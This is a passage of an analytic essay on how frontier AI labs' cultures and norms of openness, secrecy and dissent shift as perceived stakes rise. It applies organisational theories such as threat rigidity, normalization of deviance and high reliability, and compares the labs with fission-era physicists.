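# How frontier AI labs' internal cultures and norms change as perceived stakes rise

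## What were frontier AI labs like at the start, and how can change be measured?

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Meta (formerly Facebook) has run a large AI research group since 2013. All four started as fairly small groups of researchers. They now guard their methods, and some of their staff say publicly that the technology could transform the world or end human life. Most of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most or all intellectual work as well as people can.

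Along the way, the labs' norms changed. A norm is a shared expectation about how members should act, written down or not, that colleagues enforce, such as publishing research findings or keeping quiet about a project at lunch. These norms may well have changed because people in the labs came to think their work mattered more and became more careful with it. But the same years also brought the labs billions of dollars, direct competitors and far more staff, and any of those can change how an organisation behaves without anyone's beliefs changing.

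### Four research groups

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) recalled it as a "tiny start-up working in a very unfashionable area". Google bought the company in 2014, and it stayed in London, according to *DeepMind*, a profile on the website of Partnership on AI, an industry body. By the end of 2019, its researchers were publishing hundreds of papers a year and maintaining many open-source projects, and Hassabis described it as an established scientific organisation with a new layer of professional managers.

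Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, said no to a research lab for five years, then agreed in 2013 when he decided that AI would be critical to the company's future. The lab, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), was first led by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who had begun his career at Bell Labs. According to *Where Facebook AI research moves next* (2018), LeCun had told Mark Zuckerberg over dinner how a research lab should work, "particularly the idea of practicing open research", and Zuckerberg answered that openness was in the company's DNA. In 2018, Facebook said that FAIR had labs in eight cities and that its teams published "early and often" and released code and data where they could.

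Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI, a non-profit, on 11 December 2015, the same week AI researchers met in Montreal for the field's main conference. Its backers, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, had pledged $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. By 2017 it had 60 staff, according to a 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

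Dario Amodei, OpenAI's head of research, left the company at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in May 2021. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Anthropic's first funding round raised $124 million. In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei said the group had believed two things more strongly than most of their colleagues did, that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without limit, and that computing power alone would not give a model good values. But "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money," he told Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*.

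It is hard to compare Anthropic before and after its people came to believe the stakes were high, because its founders believed this from the first day and picked each other partly for that reason. FAIR is closer to the opposite case, since Facebook said it was building the lab for the company's own future.

### The norms they inherited

In the 1940s, the sociologist Robert Merton described the ethos of modern science as four norms: scientists share their findings, judge claims regardless of who makes them, put knowledge before personal gain, and subject everything to organised doubt. LeCun was still defending a version of these norms in May 2024, in a public quarrel with Musk. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) recounts that LeCun insisted research counts as science only if others can check and reproduce it, which requires publishing it in enough detail.

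AI researchers followed these norms by sending papers to a handful of conferences, posting drafts publicly online, and increasingly sharing their code. Houssard notes that the big technology companies built labs that imitated the academic environment, and took a growing part in those conferences.

The early openness was partly self-interested. LeCun had a free hand at FAIR and had almost everything published, but TNW's *How Facebook's Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020) describes the motive as not purely altruistic. One likely reason is that close relations with universities keep a company near the cutting edge, as research cited by Houssard suggests. Openness also helps with hiring. In the studies Houssard reviews, about 70% of new AI doctorates go straight into industry, and people trained to publish will presumably prefer an employer who lets them.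 Openness therefore served the company's interests, at least for a while. A lab that is open for such reasons can abandon openness when its interests change, even if nobody there has become more afraid of AI.

OpenAI went beyond inherited habit by publicly promising to be open. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". It also said it would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. It argued that an organisation with no need for profit could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

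Even so, the founders allowed for some secrecy quite early. On a mission page from its non-profit years, OpenAI repeated that it published at the top conferences and would not keep information private for private benefit. In the same sentence, it said that "in the long term" it expected to create formal processes for withholding technologies that raised safety concerns. Whether OpenAI's later secrecy broke a promise therefore depends on whether safety was the reason.

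### OpenAI in early 2020

*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), a profile in MIT Technology Review, is the best early description of a frontier lab by an outsider. Karen Hao based it on three days in OpenAI's office and nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and other experts.

She found that the staff voted every year on when AGI would arrive. They treated the vote mostly as a fun way to bond. Their guesses differed widely, but half the lab thought AGI was likely within 15 years, at a time when much of the field doubted it was possible.

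The belief also affected pay. OpenAI published a charter in 2018 setting out its duties to humanity, and it tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to it. Brockman, then chief technology officer, recited the charter "like scripture", a phrase of Hao's that TNW's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quotes.

The lab was already becoming less open. In extracts reprinted by the technology forum Slashdot, Hao reports a gap between what OpenAI said in public and how it worked in private. Employees described a preoccupation with secrecy, image and loyalty, and she attributed the decline of the founding ideals to fierce competitiveness and a growing need for funds. Many of her sources would talk only anonymously, some for fear of retaliation. Some readers in the field complained that the tone was harsher than the findings, and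 anonymous interviews tend to attract people with a grievance. The vote and the pay rule are harder to dismiss on those grounds.

In February 2020, ChatGPT was still more than two and a half years away, so the secrecy Hao described cannot be a product of the boom that followed. But Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI the previous July. Strong belief in AGI and strong financial pressure were both present when Hao visited, and we can't separate their effects on secrecy from her profile alone.

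### Perceived stakes

"Perceived stakes" means how large, and how near, the people in a lab think the good and bad consequences of their work are. It is a fact about belief, and the belief could be mistaken. Nobody has measured it steadily, but some dated statements give a rough series:

- In December 2015 OpenAI's founders wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI "might come within reach".
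- In early 2020 half of OpenAI's staff thought AGI likely within 15 years, so by about 2035.
- In May 2023 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
- In July 2023 Amodei told Fortune that things would probably go really well, with "maybe 10% or 20%" risk that they would go wrong.
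- By January 2026 Amodei was on record that anyone who eyeballed the rate of progress would expect to "get there by 2026 or 2027". The remark appears in *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), a collection of lab leaders' comments on AGI.
- In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade, while judging current models low-risk, as the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81*.
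- In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported.

The expected date has moved much closer, but it is less clear that the estimated danger has grown. Amodei's 10% to 20% was for an undefined "go wrong" and Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, so the two can't be directly compared. OpenAI's founders had already written in 2015 that the possible damage was as hard to imagine as the benefit. On this evidence, the stakes seemed enormous to the labs' founders from early on, and the main change was a growing sense that they were near.

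The series also mixes different people, and lab leaders have never agreed. In the collection that quotes Amodei, Hassabis says AGI may need one or two more big innovations, and Sutskever doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

"High stakes" can also refer to either danger or opportunity. Brockman writes in *The OpenAI Mission* that AGI has "extreme upside and downside". The danger gives a lab reason to hold back a hazardous model and listen to the colleague who objects, while the opportunity gives it reason to move fast and keep the method from competitors. In a sceptical history for the AI Now Institute, the journalist Brian Merchant points out that OpenAI had no business model before its first hit products. Its leaders expected AGI itself to bring the profits, so for them the commercial prize and the historic one were the same.

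National power, a third kind of stake, appeared early. According to Hagey and Jin, an adviser suggested in the autumn of 2017 that OpenAI could help governments and companies coordinate on advanced AI. Brockman saw a way to raise funds by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. OpenAI could sell to all of them to avoid upsetting the world order. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China was close to treason and considered quitting.

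People who agree about the stakes can also disagree about what the norms should be. Hagey and Jin describe an argument in early 2016 between Brockman, Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who lived in the same San Francisco house as Amodei. All three thought AI might change everyone's life. Brockman concluded that its makers had to tell the whole American public. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it unwise to broadcast the boldest expectations, and Amodei wanted the government told first. By 2023 Amodei was applying similar caution to model releases. He told Fortune that he supported open-source models while they were small, but worried that in two or three years the stakes would be too high to keep them safe.

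### What to track, and with what evidence

If a lab's norms have changed, the change should show in whom it hires, what it publishes, how much employees may know about each other's work, and how freely they can argue with their leaders. The evidence on all four is patchy, and each kind of source is misleading in a different way.

Hindsight and rivalry distort memoirs and interviews. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirm that Altman once agreed to step down as chief executive if the other two both asked. But they disagree about the nature of the agreement, according to the passage Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #16*. In one version, Altman made the promise in exchange for his title, while Brockman calls it informal and "purely altruistic". Accounts of Amodei's departure also differ. He had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands, which fits the story of a split over safety. Hagey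 and Jin, who spoke to people on both sides, add that he refused to work with Brockman, wanted to report directly to the board and felt he received too little credit. Both sets of motives can be true, but a founder selling a safety-minded company has good reason to emphasize safety.

Leaked messages and court exhibits are better in one respect, because people wrote them at the time and not for the public. In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it "before Stability or someone else does", and thought it would make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and the software developer Simon Willison reproduces it on his blog. It shows that a lab can have a competitive motive for openness as well as for secrecy.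 But such evidence is selective, since lawyers pick exhibits to win cases and leakers pick messages to make a point. The email also shows only what a chief executive proposed to his board, which may differ from what anyone went on to do.

Resignation letters over-represent people unhappy enough to leave and free enough to say so. Employees who stay mostly say nothing, whether or not they are content. A series of letters raising alarm could mean a lab has become more dangerous, or only that it now employs many more people who might write one.

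Company documents are polished, and they can change after publication. The day after OpenAI's launch, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the founders' hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The copy of the announcement on OpenAI's website ends that sentence with "as possible". Someone who read only the later wording would think the founders had put no safety condition on distributing AI.

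Legal filings carry a penalty for falsehood, which ought to make them more reliable than speeches. The State of AI, a news site, argues that talk of extinction carried little risk for Anthropic, and even helped its brand, until its officers had to sign a statement of risks for the US securities regulator. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called these the wildest risk factors in the history of stock-market listings and gave the section's length as 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing the danger down "quite a lot" so as to sound like a normal business. The section's length is little help in deciding between these readings, because lawyers have their own reasons to list every conceivable risk, and the second-longest section in the same comparison, from a quantum-computing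 company, ran to 50,400 words.

Paper counts need to be interpreted as carefully as the other evidence, even though they look more objective. Houssard sampled from a database of about 130,000 papers that come with code, so the sample excludes work that companies never released. Industry authors in the sample mostly wrote with academics, so a lab's total depends on how joint papers are credited. Counts also give a minor result the same weight as a paper explaining how to build a flagship model, so a lab could publish as many papers as ever while withholding everything a competitor would want.

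## What does research on organisations predict when the stakes seem to rise?

Sociologists and management researchers have studied organisations under danger, growth and rivalry for more than a century, and they disagree about how these conditions change them. Some expect a threatened organisation to become more closed and stop listening. Others have found organisations that danger seems to keep unusually attentive. Still others expect much the same changes in any growing company, whatever its staff believe about the stakes. None of these theories was developed for AI labs, so applying them takes some extrapolation, but each yields a prediction that could be checked against a lab's record.

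### Threat and the narrowing of control

In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that individuals, groups and organisations react to threat in a similar way, which they called threat rigidity. Amabile and Conti (1999), who used the theory to study a company cutting staff, define a threat as an outside event or circumstance in which people foresee harm to their vital interests. Under threat, people take in less information and rely more on what they already know. Control moves to fewer people higher in the hierarchy, procedures become more formal and budgets tighten. These changes push an organisation towards whatever it already does best, whether or not that suits the new situation.

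If this holds for AI labs, a lab surprised by a rival's release is likely to let fewer people decide what it releases and fewer see research outside their own project. It is also likely to put more money into the method it knows, such as training larger models, and less into exploratory work.

According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper, a group becomes more cohesive when it blames a threat on an outside source and expects to win. When members blame their own group or expect to lose, cohesion falls, leaders become insecure and dissent appears. In an AI lab, staff who mainly fear a competitor should therefore unite behind their leaders, while staff who mainly fear the model they are building should quarrel with them, because the model is the lab's own work.

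It may also matter whether people see AGI as a threat or an opportunity. In *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, threats had the effects that earlier research predicted, but opportunities did not. If a lab becomes more centralised because its leaders see a great opportunity, the change would therefore need another explanation.

The evidence for threat rigidity is thinner than its popularity suggests. Staw and his colleagues reviewed other people's research, much of it experiments from the 1940s and 1950s on individuals, and said their conclusions were more speculative than they would have liked. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found that later researchers often strayed from the theory's assumptions, and asked for more clarity about which threats produce rigidity. Staw and his colleagues thought rigidity could be useful when conditions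 change gradually, because a proven response may still be the right one. They thought it was dangerous when conditions change so much that past experience no longer applies, which is roughly what many people in AI labs expect.

### How a warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about ten years studying why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. She found what she called the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from safety rules because nothing has gone wrong yet.

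The departure concerned the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, which were made by the contractor Morton Thiokol. The original design did not allow for any erosion of the seals. When hot gas eroded one anyway, engineers calculated that the joint could tolerate the damage, and NASA kept flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost a second shuttle, describes this first decision as the turning point. From then on, engineers took further erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted, and when the erosion got worse, they widened the range they considered acceptable. NASA later moved the joint from its most critical category to a milder one, assuming that a second ring would hold if the first failed. It closed the problem in its reporting system a month before the launch.

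Vaughan's *System Effects* explains how competent people could do this. One cause was production pressure. NASA needed Congress to renew its funding every year, so it had to keep to a launch schedule. It would still ground the shuttle for an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to survive. Past success also gave false assurance, because several flights without seal erosion might follow one with it, and every safe return made the seals look less worrying.

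Vaughan calls the remaining cause structural secrecy. Everyone at the agency knew about the erosion, but senior managers depended on project engineers to interpret it. Each level of review shortened the analysis for the next, so the conclusion reached senior managers without many of the doubts. NASA's safety staff depended on the agency for their funding and authority, and could not run their own tests.

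On the evening before Challenger's launch, forecasters predicted colder weather than at any previous shuttle launch. During a two-and-a-half-hour teleconference among 34 people in three places, Thiokol's engineers recommended delaying the launch until the temperature was at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

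The engineers had little data to answer him with. A year earlier, a shuttle had launched after three very cold nights on the pad, and gas had got past the first ring and reached the second. The engineers had wanted to test the effect of cold, but the tests had stayed a low priority because such weather seemed unlikely to return. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the evidence they had. Engineers normally had to prove a launch was safe, but that night NASA expected them to prove it was unsafe. Thiokol's managers asked for a private break, voted without the engineers and withdrew the objection. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

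Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* relates the argument of Vaughan's 1996 book that managers thought the launch was safe, partly because they had followed all the procedures. The book set out to dismantle the account given by the press and the first official inquiry, which mostly held that managers had knowingly gambled with lives. Everyone at NASA knew that a failed booster could kill the crew, but this did not stop the drift, because most of them did not think that this particular flaw put the crew at risk.

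Similar drift should show in an AI lab's documents. Labs issue a system card with a new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Most also have a safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. If Vaughan's pattern applies, after a run of releases without disaster a lab will start to describe former warning signs as expected behaviour, loosen its thresholds, and ask people who object to prove that a model is dangerous. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that this has already begun.

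A lab may loosen a rule because it has learned that a test was useless, which is not normalization. The investigation board's report helps distinguish the two by noting that NASA's engineers understood what was happening to the seals but never understood why. A lab has learned something if it drops a safeguard after finding out why a model misbehaved, but it is repeating NASA's mistake if it does so only because the misbehaviour has done no harm so far.

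The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing. NASA had been flying with foam damage for years. After Challenger, it had moved managers, rewritten its rules and set up a new safety office, and some staff took the number of reforms as proof that the agency had changed. The accident investigation board found the same causes at work in both accidents. This is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it seems, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that compares them, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). Both cases were also studied because they ended in disaster. Many organisations may bend their rules for years without harm, and no commission investigates how many do. Vaughan acknowledges part of this problem, noting that hindsight hides the mistakes that NASA's reforms did prevent.

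### Organisations that danger keeps alert

In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They looked at air traffic control, an electricity grid and US Navy aircraft carriers, and *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports on the carriers. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but its crew set much of it aside during flight operations. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flights on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first. The Navy does not punish a sailor who turns out to be wrong, and often publicly congratulates one who was right.

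A carrier's crew changes almost completely about every forty months. The researchers concluded that this turnover, despite its risks, partly helps safety, because constant retraining and new arrivals keep people questioning routines, while a stable workplace tends to become complacent. Reliability also takes time and money. When the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's preparation to save money, the risks to crew and equipment visibly increased.

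Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld drew this research together in 1999 and described five habits of reliable organisations. Their members treat small failures as signs of larger trouble, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely and prepare to recover from surprises. They also let the person who knows most about a problem decide, regardless of rank. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* retells two of their examples. An engineer received champagne for admitting a costly error, and a sailor received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, although the report grounded every aircraft on the ship.

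On this view, a lab whose staff think the stakes are rising should record more near misses, investigate smaller oddities, and let junior researchers stop a training run or a release. A rise in reported incidents would be a good sign. Weick and his co-authors cite a study by Amy Edmondson in which better-led hospital nursing units reported more errors because their nurses felt free to admit them.

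It is much less clear that danger causes these habits. The Berkeley group chose its cases because they were reliable, so the research shows that people can do dangerous work attentively but gives little evidence of how often danger makes them attentive. The group also studied parts of organisations. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that flight operations are only one of an aircraft carrier's many tasks, and the rest of the ship may work quite differently. The habits can also disappear quickly. APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, discusses a US submarine that went from high to low reliability within hours and hit a Japanese fishing boat after crew members did not question their commander, although their jobs required it.

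Charles Perrow raised a deeper objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody foresaw. The systems are also "tightly coupled", so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Operators need the freedom to use their own judgement when interactions are unforeseen, but tight coupling requires strict central control, and Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide both. Weick and his co-authors replied that attentive staff understand a complex system better and can slow it down. Both arguments have some force for AI, because a lab can usually pause a training run but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

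Scott Sagan tested the two schools against the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of near-accidents, which suggests that high stakes are not enough to produce care. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for a saboteur and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the one ordering nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan also found that commanders had reason to play such events down, to protect their careers and their units, so the organisation learned less from them than it could have. This is a serious problem for the optimistic theory, which depends on people reporting what went wrong.

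### Leaving and objecting

Whether people speak up also depends on how easily they can leave. The economist Albert Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and the railway felt little pressure from losing them because it could count on public money. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that members of any failing organisation can leave ("exit") or object from within ("voice"). When leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation stops hearing their objections. Loyalty keeps some of them in place long enough to argue, although leaders listen more to someone who might really leave.

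AI researchers can usually find another job, so Hirschman's basic model predicts that a lab will lose its most worried staff early and have less internal dissent afterwards. The group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic seems to fit this prediction, at least to the extent that they left over safety.

But Hirschman also described an exception that fits these labs well. Someone who quits an organisation that endangers everyone remains in danger, unlike a customer who gives up on a bad shop. The worse things get, the stronger the case for staying to prevent the worst. Hirschman had in mind officials who stayed in the US government during the Vietnam War. He thought that when such people do leave, they should denounce the organisation and fight it from outside. His argument implies that as perceived stakes rise, worried employees will stay longer than they otherwise would, and more of those who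 leave will do so publicly.

### What happens to a founder's mission

Max Weber's account of how movements age also applies to founder-led companies. In *Economy and Society*, he described charismatic authority, which rests on followers' belief that a leader has exceptional gifts or a special mission. It doesn't last in its pure form, because followers want salaries and careers, somebody has to settle the succession, and a large staff can't all take instructions from one person. Authority therefore moves into formal positions, contracts and written rules, a process Weber called the routinisation of charisma.

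In 1911, Robert Michels described how a small group of officials had come to run Germany's Social Democratic Party, even though the party was campaigning for democracy. A mass party needed full-time staff, who acquired skills and controlled the party's newspapers and funds. They came to care more about keeping the party going than about its original purpose, a change sociologists call goal displacement.

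In 1949 Philip Selznick described how outside supporters can also influence an organisation. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency set up to develop a poor region of the United States, won over powerful local farming interests by giving them a say in its programmes, and they then changed its policies to suit themselves.

A lab that follows this path will keep its mission statement, perhaps in vaguer words, but will settle its real disputes according to revenue and its place in the race. Investors and large customers will gain influence over what the mission allows. Safety work can lose its purpose in a similar way. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns that people may carry out risk-management procedures for their own sake, without reducing any risk.

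This theory is easy to overuse. A lab's leaders can always say that they need money to carry out the mission, and they may be right. The useful evidence comes from cases where the lab had to choose between money and the mission. Routine also has advantages, since a written rule can restrain a founder whom nobody dares to contradict.

### Why rivals grow alike

In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar, even when this does not make them work better, and gave three reasons. Governments, funders and big customers impose the same demands on all of them. When nobody is sure what works, managers copy whichever organisation looks successful. And professionals who trained in the same places and move between the same employers bring the same idea of good practice with them.

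All three conditions exist in AI, so labs are likely to adopt similar policies within a short time of each other, even when their leaders disagree about the danger. Meta and Anthropic are a good comparison because they began with very different beliefs about that danger. If both came to guard their methods equally closely, fear of the technology would be a poor explanation for Meta's secrecy. If their policies continued to differ in ways that matched their beliefs, that would be evidence that perceived stakes matter.

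Similarity alone doesn't prove copying, since two labs could respond separately to the same risk. Dates and wording help distinguish copying from separate responses. Leaders also respond differently to the same outside pressure. George et al. (2006) combine this line of research with threat rigidity, arguing that an organisation's response depends partly on whether its decision-makers see a threat to legitimacy or a chance to gain it.

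### Shared findings and shared secrets

The labs started out with the scientific norm of sharing findings, which Merton called "communism" because results become common property and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Since scientists earn credit by publishing, a lab that stops publishing takes away part of their reward. Merton's account suggests that researchers will resist, or leave for somewhere more open. But scientists can suspend the norm when they are afraid, as physicists did during the Second World War.

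Georg Simmel's writing from 1906 suggests that secrecy is attractive in itself. People who share a secret feel set apart, and they have to trust each other because any one of them could give it away. Simmel also noticed that secret societies tend to reveal their knowledge to members gradually and to concentrate power at the top. If a lab becomes more secretive, its staff might therefore become more loyal and obedient, at least those who know the most.

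Both accounts can be right about different people. Scientists who want a public reputation may leave, and those who stay may value being on the inside. Departures, and how long people stay after a lab becomes more secretive, would show which effect is larger.

### Where the predictions conflict

Suppose a junior researcher finds something strange in a model's behaviour a week before its release. In a lab with threat rigidity, a few executives decide what to do, and they may hear only a short version of the problem. In a lab where deviance has become normal, someone files the behaviour under a known category and notes that earlier models did something similar, and the release goes ahead. In a high-reliability lab, the researcher can stop the release, and colleagues are grateful even if the alarm turns out to be false. Different teams in the same lab might respond in different ways. Secrecy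 makes the high-reliability response less likely, because people can't spot trouble in a project they aren't allowed to see.

The theories also differ in what sets the change off, and only some of them need anyone to believe that AI is dangerous.

| Theory | What sets it off | Prediction for a lab | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat rigidity (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton) | Any outside threat, including a commercial one | Fewer people decide, and staff see less of each other's work | High reliability, over who decides and who knows |
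| Normalization of deviance (Vaughan) | Schedule pressure and a run of releases without disaster | Former warning signs become expected behaviour, and objectors must prove danger | High reliability, over how people treat small failures |
| High reliability (Weick, Roberts) | Physical danger, with leaders who pay for safety | More reported near misses, and junior staff can halt a release | Threat rigidity and normalization of deviance; also Perrow's and Sagan's doubts |
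| Exit, voice and loyalty (Hirschman) | Members think the organisation is getting worse | Worried staff leave early if they can escape the harm; if they can't, they leave late and publicly | High reliability, if the people who would report problems have gone |
| Routine and goal displacement (Weber, Michels, Selznick) | Growth, age and the need for outside support | The mission stays on paper while revenue and survival settle disputes | Any account in which stronger belief protects the mission |
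| Growing alike (DiMaggio and Powell) | Uncertainty, common funders and regulators, shared hiring | Rival labs adopt similar policies at about the same time, whatever they believe | Any account in which a lab's own beliefs decide its norms |
| Common ownership of results (Merton) | Limits on publication | Researchers resist secrecy or leave | Simmel, over what secrecy does to loyalty |
| The bond of secrecy (Simmel) | Knowledge that only members share | Insiders grow more loyal, and leaders gain control | Merton; also high reliability, which needs information to travel |

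## What happened in earlier fields whose researchers came to fear their own results?

Nuclear physicists in 1939 and molecular biologists in 1974 decided that some of their own work was too dangerous to continue as usual. The physicists tried to stop publishing, and within four years the US Army controlled most of their work. The biologists stopped certain experiments, explained why publicly, and resumed work under published rules two years later. People at AI labs compare themselves with both groups. How well either comparison fits depends on why the two episodes ended differently.

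### Szilard's campaign to withhold fission

In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard imagined a chain reaction, in which an atom struck by a neutron gives off more neutrons, which strike more atoms. The idea began to worry him that year, five years before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that in 1935 Szilard suggested a pact to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, under which nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only with each other.

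British physicists thought Szilard's proposed reaction would not work and considered the secrecy alien to science. They had some reason to ignore him. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace (2014), in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that his patent relied on a nuclear process nobody had observed, and called Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary".

Szilard heard about fission in New York in January 1939 and proposed to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that they keep the work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later said that both of them had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

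By mid-March, experiments at Columbia and in Paris had shown that fission releases neutrons. The Paris team, under Frédéric Joliot, published straight away. On 15 March German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later Szilard pressed Fermi again. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers.

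Szilard and his friends then devised a way to delay publication while protecting the credit that Merton saw as scientists' reward. Physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, so that the date of receipt proved who had been first, but the editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr doubted the plan would work but was willing to try it.

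Joliot refused to withhold his results. According to Weart, he believed in open science and expected somebody else to publish if he did not, and his team needed to be first to raise money for industrial nuclear power. Fear of the bomb hardly affected the decision, because the French thought a weapon was many years away. The proposal had also come from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Fermi, who would have had more influence, had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy. A mistaken American news report then persuaded the French that the secret was already out.

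Almost every important laboratory had been willing to withhold its fission results, but the plan failed because Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

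### From the journals to the army

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States kept publishing. Szilard asked a new government committee to act, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who held back papers, since they were giving up a chance to build their reputations. In April 1940 an admiral attending the committee told the physicists to censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

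Szilard had already withheld one of his own papers. He now wanted Fermi to suppress a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when a senior colleague at Columbia asked him to. German physicists later measured carbon wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

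In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley describing the first step towards making plutonium, a bomb material. The Berkeley physicists had not seen the connection to bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used the occasion to propose a plan to journal editors. His committee would read papers on fission before publication and circulate the sensitive ones to a few people. He expected the papers to be published eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks American journals had stopped publishing sensitive fission research, without any government involvement.

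Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but felt the country was now "essentially on a war basis". The physics had advanced since 1939, but the more obvious change was that France was collapsing. Rivalry had also eased because European physicists had gone silent, so an American who held back a result no longer risked losing the credit to someone in Paris.

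Outsiders could learn something from the silence itself. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now appeared once a month instead of twice. Soviet physicists noticed that prominent names had vanished from the journals and guessed that the Americans had a programme.

Wellerstein told Grace that control then passed from individual physicists to the journals, to civilian agencies and, by 1943, to the army. The physicists had expected secrecy to be temporary and under their own control. "They were wrong," Wellerstein writes in *Restricted Data*, as quoted in Science for the People. Shapin (2021) explains in *Loose Talk* that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data about making nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produced them, inside or outside the government, so that such knowledge was "born secret".

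### Groves and the colloquium

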